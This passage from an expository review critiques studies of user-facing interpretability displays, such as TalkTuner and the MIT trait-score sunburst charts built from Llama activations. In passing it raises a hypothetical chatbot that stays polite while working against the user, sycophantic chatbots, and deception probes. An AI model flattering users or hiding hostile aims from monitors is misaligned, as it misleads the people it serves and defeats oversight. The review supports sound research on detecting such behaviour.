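The controls were the most useful part. Nearly half of the participants used them to find biased answers. One, who had asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary, got only eight days after he set his status to low. Three noticed that answers became more detailed when they set the gender to male. By changing one setting and comparing the replies, these users ran a swap test by hand, without needing to know what an activation is.

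Participants said they wanted to see what the chatbot had inferred about them (an average rating of 6.11 out of 7), though five called the experience uncomfortable and seven worried about privacy. Ten connected their trust in the chatbot with the accuracy of these inferences. That is a sensible basis for trust, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether the dashboard helped participants judge the chatbot's answers more accurately. They also acknowledge that their sample was small and highly educated.

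### A preview of the chatbot's personality

TalkTuner displays what the model has inferred about the user, while a group at the MIT Media Lab has built displays of the model's own character. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) studied people who create a personal chatbot by writing a system prompt and learn how it behaves only by talking to it. In the study, 80 online volunteers designed a companion to give emotional support. Before the chat, 42 of them saw a round "sunburst" chart that predicted the companion's traits from their prompt, and the other 38 saw only a list of the traits with definitions.

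The chatbot ran on a Llama model with 3 billion weights. The researchers used difference in means to find a direction for each of eight pairs of opposite traits, such as empathetic and unempathetic. The chart showed a score for each pair, which was how far the activation at the end of the system prompt lay along that direction. To check the scores, the researchers had Claude Haiku write system prompts that expressed a trait at levels from 1 to 5, and measured how much of the variation in scores the requested level explained ($R^2$). The requested level explained 90% of the variation for the best trait and only 34% for hallucination.

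The participants rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. But compared with the control group, they revised their prompts no more often, ended up with similar chatbots, and felt no more able to predict unintended behaviour.

The one reported difference between the groups' answers to the survey was in trust. Researchers usually describe the size of such a difference with Cohen's $d$, which divides the gap between two group averages by the typical spread of individual scores:

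$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the two averages and $s$ is the standard deviation within the groups. After the chat, people who had seen the chart rated their trust at 5.60 on average and the others at 5.13. Since $s$ was about 1 point, $d$ is a little under 0.5 (the paper gives 0.46).

Karny and colleagues conclude that the chart increased trust, but the evidence is weak. The group that would see the chart already trusted the chatbot somewhat more beforehand, though chance could explain the difference, and trust did not change more in one group than in the other. The p-value for the trust comparison was 0.042, and none of the other nine comparisons in the same table fell below 0.05. Even if the chart did raise trust, the benefit would be unclear, because the people who trusted the chatbot more did not report predicting it any better.

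The finding that has attracted more attention is that participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. They expected more empathy, honesty and humour than the scores showed, and less sycophancy. Their predictions correlated with the scores (0.68 for empathy), so they had a fair idea of which prompts would produce a warmer chatbot, but they misjudged the absolute level. However, participants could not have known that a score of 0.3 for empathy means 30% of the highest score the researchers obtained from prompts written to be as empathetic as possible. Much of the misjudgement may therefore have arisen because participants and researchers used different scales. The researchers also suspect that converting the ratings made people's predictions look more extreme than they were.

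In MIT's *3 Questions* (2026), an interview published when the team presented this study at a conference, Pataranutaporn concludes that transparency alone is not enough. He points to a follow-up in which the display changes during the conversation.

### Six traits, updated at every turn

The follow-up is *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency*, by Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026). It uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and covers empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness.

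For each trait, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote five pairs of contrasting system prompts. In a pair for empathy, one prompt asks for deep understanding and compassion, and the other for detachment and attention to facts only. The researchers combined these ten prompts with 40 questions, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job, which gave 400 responses per trait. A language model rated how strongly each response showed the trait, and the researchers discarded those that didn't match their prompt. They then used difference in means on the remaining responses to compute the trait's direction $v$. Toxicity and sycophancy needed 2,000 responses and a stronger judge, partly because the model often refused to follow the prompts.

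The score of a new activation $a$ is

$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

An earlier version of the paper used cosine similarity, which ignores the length of $a$. To illustrate the current score with activations of only two numbers, if $v = (3, 4)$ and $a = (6, 3)$, the top of the fraction is 3 × 6 + 4 × 3 = 30 and the bottom is 3² + 4² = 25, so the score is 1.2. Since $v$ is the step from the average unempathetic response to the average empathetic one, $a$ reaches 1.2 such steps along that direction, measured from zero.

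A score of zero isn't necessarily neutral. In an invented example, the empathetic responses average (5, 6) and the unempathetic ones (2, 2), so their difference is again (3, 4). The empathetic average scores 1.56, the unempathetic average 0.56, and the point halfway between them 1.06. An activation that scores 1.2 is then only slightly on the empathetic side. The display labels every positive score "empathetic" and every negative one "unempathetic", so it would label even the average unempathetic response "empathetic". The researchers rescale the scores, dividing positive ones by the highest value and negative ones by the lowest value they saw in simulated conversations, but this doesn't move the zero. Zero may happen to be near neutral in the real model, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

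To validate the scores, the researchers had Claude write 100 system prompts per trait, ten at each of ten requested levels, and paired each with 20 questions. At layer 11, which they chose because it gave the best fit across all traits, the requested level explained at least 90% of the variation in the score for every trait. Human raters' judgments of the trait levels differed from the requested levels by about one point on the ten-point scale.

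### What the 246 participants did

Each participant completed two sessions, one with a plain assistant and one with a bold chatbot willing to play any character. In each session, they read the chatbot's system prompt one sentence at a time and rated the six traits they expected it to show, from −10 for one extreme to +10 for its opposite. They then chatted freely for ten minutes and rated the traits again based on what they had observed.

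Nobody saw a display in the first session. For the second, the researchers assigned people at random to one of three groups:

- 81 people again saw only a list of trait definitions.
- 85 saw a sunburst computed from the system prompt, which stayed the same throughout the chat.
- 80 saw a sunburst that changed after every message, with a panel that plotted one trait's history and signals that drew attention to the trait that had just moved most.

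The researchers measured each person's error against the activation scores. They rescaled the ratings to run from −1 to 1 and calculated

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6}(\text{rating}_t - \text{score}_t)^2}$$

where $t$ runs over the six traits. Someone who is off by 0.5 on five traits and by 1 on the sixth has an error of about 0.61. That is typical of the first session, in which average errors lay between about 0.6 and 0.7. On the scale that participants used, this means missing by six or seven points per trait.

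In the second session, people with either display made smaller errors than people without one. The table gives the difference as $d$, where a negative value means smaller errors with a display.

| When people rated the traits | Score used as the standard | Displays against no display |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | System prompt alone | −0.49 |
| After the chat | System prompt alone | −0.34 |
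| After the chat | Last turn | −0.35 |
| After the chat | Average of all turns | −0.36 |

Karny and colleagues treat the last row as the main result because the final question asked people to rate the chatbot over the whole conversation. The changing display also beat the static one on that measure ($d$ = −0.32, p = 0.037), but the displays did not differ significantly on the other two ratings after the chat. The choice of main measure is reasonable, but the researchers had not registered it publicly in advance, and they recommend that future replications do so. The benefit was mainly among people who talked to the role-playing chatbot, which was harder to predict.

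### How large is an effect of 0.36?

A $d$ of 0.36 means that a randomly drawn person from the display groups has a smaller error than a randomly drawn person from the control group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. For a $d$ of 0.32, the figure is 59%.

An effect of 0.36 is a reduction in error of about 0.06, or 0.6 points on the scale from −10 to +10, for people who were missing by six or seven points. This estimate uses a standard deviation of roughly 0.17 for individual errors, inferred from the differences the paper reports between the two chatbots in the first session. The paper also gives the display groups' average error as 0.33, which would be a far larger improvement, but that figure doesn't fit the reported $d$ or the paper's example of a low-error participant, whose error was 0.53.

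The two displays beat no display by an average of 0.36, and the changing display beat the static one by 0.32, so the static display gained about 0.2 and the changing one about 0.5. Chance could produce a gain of 0.2 in groups of this size. The static display therefore looks nearly as ineffective here as it did in the earlier study, and most of the evidence for displays comes from the changing one. These estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the effect of 0.36 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.6.

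The study also found that people without a display grew more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot (by 0.41 on a seven-point scale) and trusted it more (by 0.27), while people with a display showed no significant change. It concludes that displays temper overconfidence. This would be valuable, since explanations can produce false confidence. But a significant change in one group and no significant change in the others is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the changes. The finding also fits poorly with the earlier study, which concluded that a display raises trust.

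### Is the score a measure of behaviour?

All of these results are based on taking the activation score as the right answer. No independent person read the conversations and rated how empathetic or sycophantic the chatbot had been. The experiment therefore shows that people who see the scores give ratings closer to them. This is evidence that they understand the chatbot better only if the scores track its behaviour.

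Karny and colleagues reply that participants could not just copy an answer, because they had to combine many turns into one judgement. That is true of the main measure for the changing display, but not of the rating before the chat, where the display showed the scores that served as the standard. This comparison had the largest effect, and the researchers describe it as mainly a check that people could read the chart. Even on the main measure, a display can reduce error without teaching anything about behaviour. If the zero of a trait's score is off-centre, the display lets people learn where the scores usually lie, which they can't learn from the replies alone.

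The validation doesn't settle the matter, because it tested the scores against the trait level that the researchers had requested in a system prompt. A score could follow that level closely by registering the wording of the instruction, as some deception probes appear to do, whatever the chatbot went on to say. The human raters' labels checked the requested level, not the activation scores. The researchers also derived each direction from whole replies but computed the scores after each user message, so a score may partly reflect what the user has just asked about.

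One participant, P224, shows the difficulty. P224 asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and on narrating audiobooks, ignored the display, and gave the chatbot the maximum rating for empathy. The empathy score had been negative on every turn, averaging −0.38. The researchers present this as a large error by someone who trusted the text, although they acknowledge that the replies read as supportive. The chatbot may instead have been supportive and the score wrong. The data can't show which reading is correct, but a person looking for support would care mainly about the replies.

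A second participant, P146, had the static chart, which showed the assistant as very slightly empathetic. P146 found the assistant "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy at −0.7. The conversation had turned to personal finance by then, and the activation scores, which P146 couldn't see, had fallen to about −0.5. In this case, the rating P146 gave from reading the text roughly matched the activation scores.

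In the first session, people without a display agreed less closely with the scores after ten minutes of conversation than they had after reading the system prompt alone. Their average error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-player. Karny and colleagues infer that visible replies don't help people understand the model. But the same pattern would appear if the scores mostly reflected the prompt and the model's replies departed from it.

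Some traits may also be hard to bring out. In simulated conversations with the assistant, messages designed to elicit empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66, while messages designed to elicit sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the messages did little to make the assistant sycophantic, or the score barely registers sycophancy when it occurs. The distinction matters for a display meant to warn people about flattering chatbots, and human ratings of the replies would help settle it.

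The model is also small, at 8 billion weights. The researchers moved up from 3 billion because smaller models conversed too inconsistently for the analysis, and they limit their findings to the model they used. A display might add less for a larger model if people can predict that model more easily from its system prompt, or it might add more if the model is better at sounding kind while something else goes on in its activations.

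### Would a display based on the text do as well?

A language model could instead read the conversation after every turn, rate the same six traits, and feed its ratings into the same sunburst and history panel. Users would get the same reminders to watch for change and the same running summary. If they improved as much, the gain would come from having a summary and would not require activations. The studies of lie detection give some reason to expect this, since judges that read only text often did as well as probes.

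Neither MIT study included such a display, and neither did TalkTuner or the study of ELIA described below. The MIT team could have built one fairly easily, because GPT-4.1 models already rated the responses from which the team derived the trait directions. Activations would still have one advantage, because the software can compute a score from the system prompt before the chatbot replies. A judge that rates replies has to wait for some, although it could also make a forecast from the prompt.

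A fair test would need four groups: one with no display, one with a display driven by activations, one with a display driven by text, and one with a display of plausible but random changes. The random display is needed because any moving chart may make people pay closer attention. Several raters who had seen no display would read each conversation and rate the traits, and the researchers would measure participants' errors against those ratings. A further test would use a chatbot trained to be polite while working against the user's interests. Its activations might contain information that its text does not, so a display based on them could be worth showing.

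Only the provider of a closed commercial chatbot could run such a display on it, because only the provider has access to the model's activations. Karny and colleagues warn that a provider could quietly lower the sycophancy reading to make its product look safer. Users could not detect this from the display. An outside auditor would have to recompute the scores, which requires white-box access.

### Other interfaces for people who aren't specialists

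Some researchers want to show users more than a handful of trait scores. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that runs three kinds of analysis on OLMo, an open model. One estimates which words of the prompt influenced the answer. Another places the prompt on a map of tasks, so that "The capital of France is" lands near other questions about capitals. The third draws a graph of the internal features that led to the answer. A second model takes each chart as input and generates an explanation in ordinary language.

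Eighteen computer science undergraduates spent about an hour with ELIA. They rated each page on a five-point scale for clarity, ease of use and plausibility, and preferred the interactive map and graph to the heatmap of influential words. They also answered three multiple-choice questions per page, of which novices got 95% right and the most experienced students 100%. Eidt and Feldhus found no significant correlation between experience and score, and take this as a sign that the explanations reduced barriers for beginners.

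The study can't support that conclusion. With scores this close to the maximum, the questions were probably too easy to separate people who understood from people who didn't. A correlation among 18 people has to reach about 0.47 to be significant, so the observed 0.30 could well be real even though it falls short. The study had no group without the explanations, so nobody knows how the students would have scored from the charts alone. The students also often asked the person running the session for context. Most of the evidence is their ratings, and the paper's limitations section describes the study as "limited to subjective ratings". As with the MIT chart, people can rate something as clear and still misunderstand it.

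ELIA checks its explanations, and between 87% and 100% of the claims passed, depending on the type of analysis. For a claim about numbers, the software compares the claim with the data. For a more general claim, the model that wrote the explanation also judges whether the claim is plausible. In one published example, the model approved a statement about the role of early layers largely because it matched what is generally believed about them, so the same check would approve a textbook statement about almost any model.

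Benabdallah (2026), in *Interpretative Interfaces*, argues that explanations are the wrong goal because they present the system as the authority and encourage readers to stop asking questions. She thinks people come to understand complicated things by handling them. She draws on the history of the book, in which margins gave readers room to comment on and dispute the text. In her proposed interface, a user picks one token, follows its position from layer to layer on a two-dimensional map, and writes notes while doing so. Her team is also designing many ways to draw the layers because they believe no single picture is correct.

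TalkTuner gives her argument some support, since participants discovered biases by changing a setting and comparing answers, not by reading an account of the model. But those participants could check their ideas against the chatbot's replies, whereas someone who follows a token across a map has no such check. A map that reduces hundreds of dimensions to two can also place tokens close together that are far apart in the model. The notes would record how a reader interpreted the map, which may be worthwhile for the scholars Benabdallah has in mind, but an auditor would still have to test each idea by changing the activation. The project was at an early stage when she described it. Its prototype used GPT-2, a 12-layer model with 124 million weights, and the workshops where scientists, teachers and artists would try it had not yet taken place.
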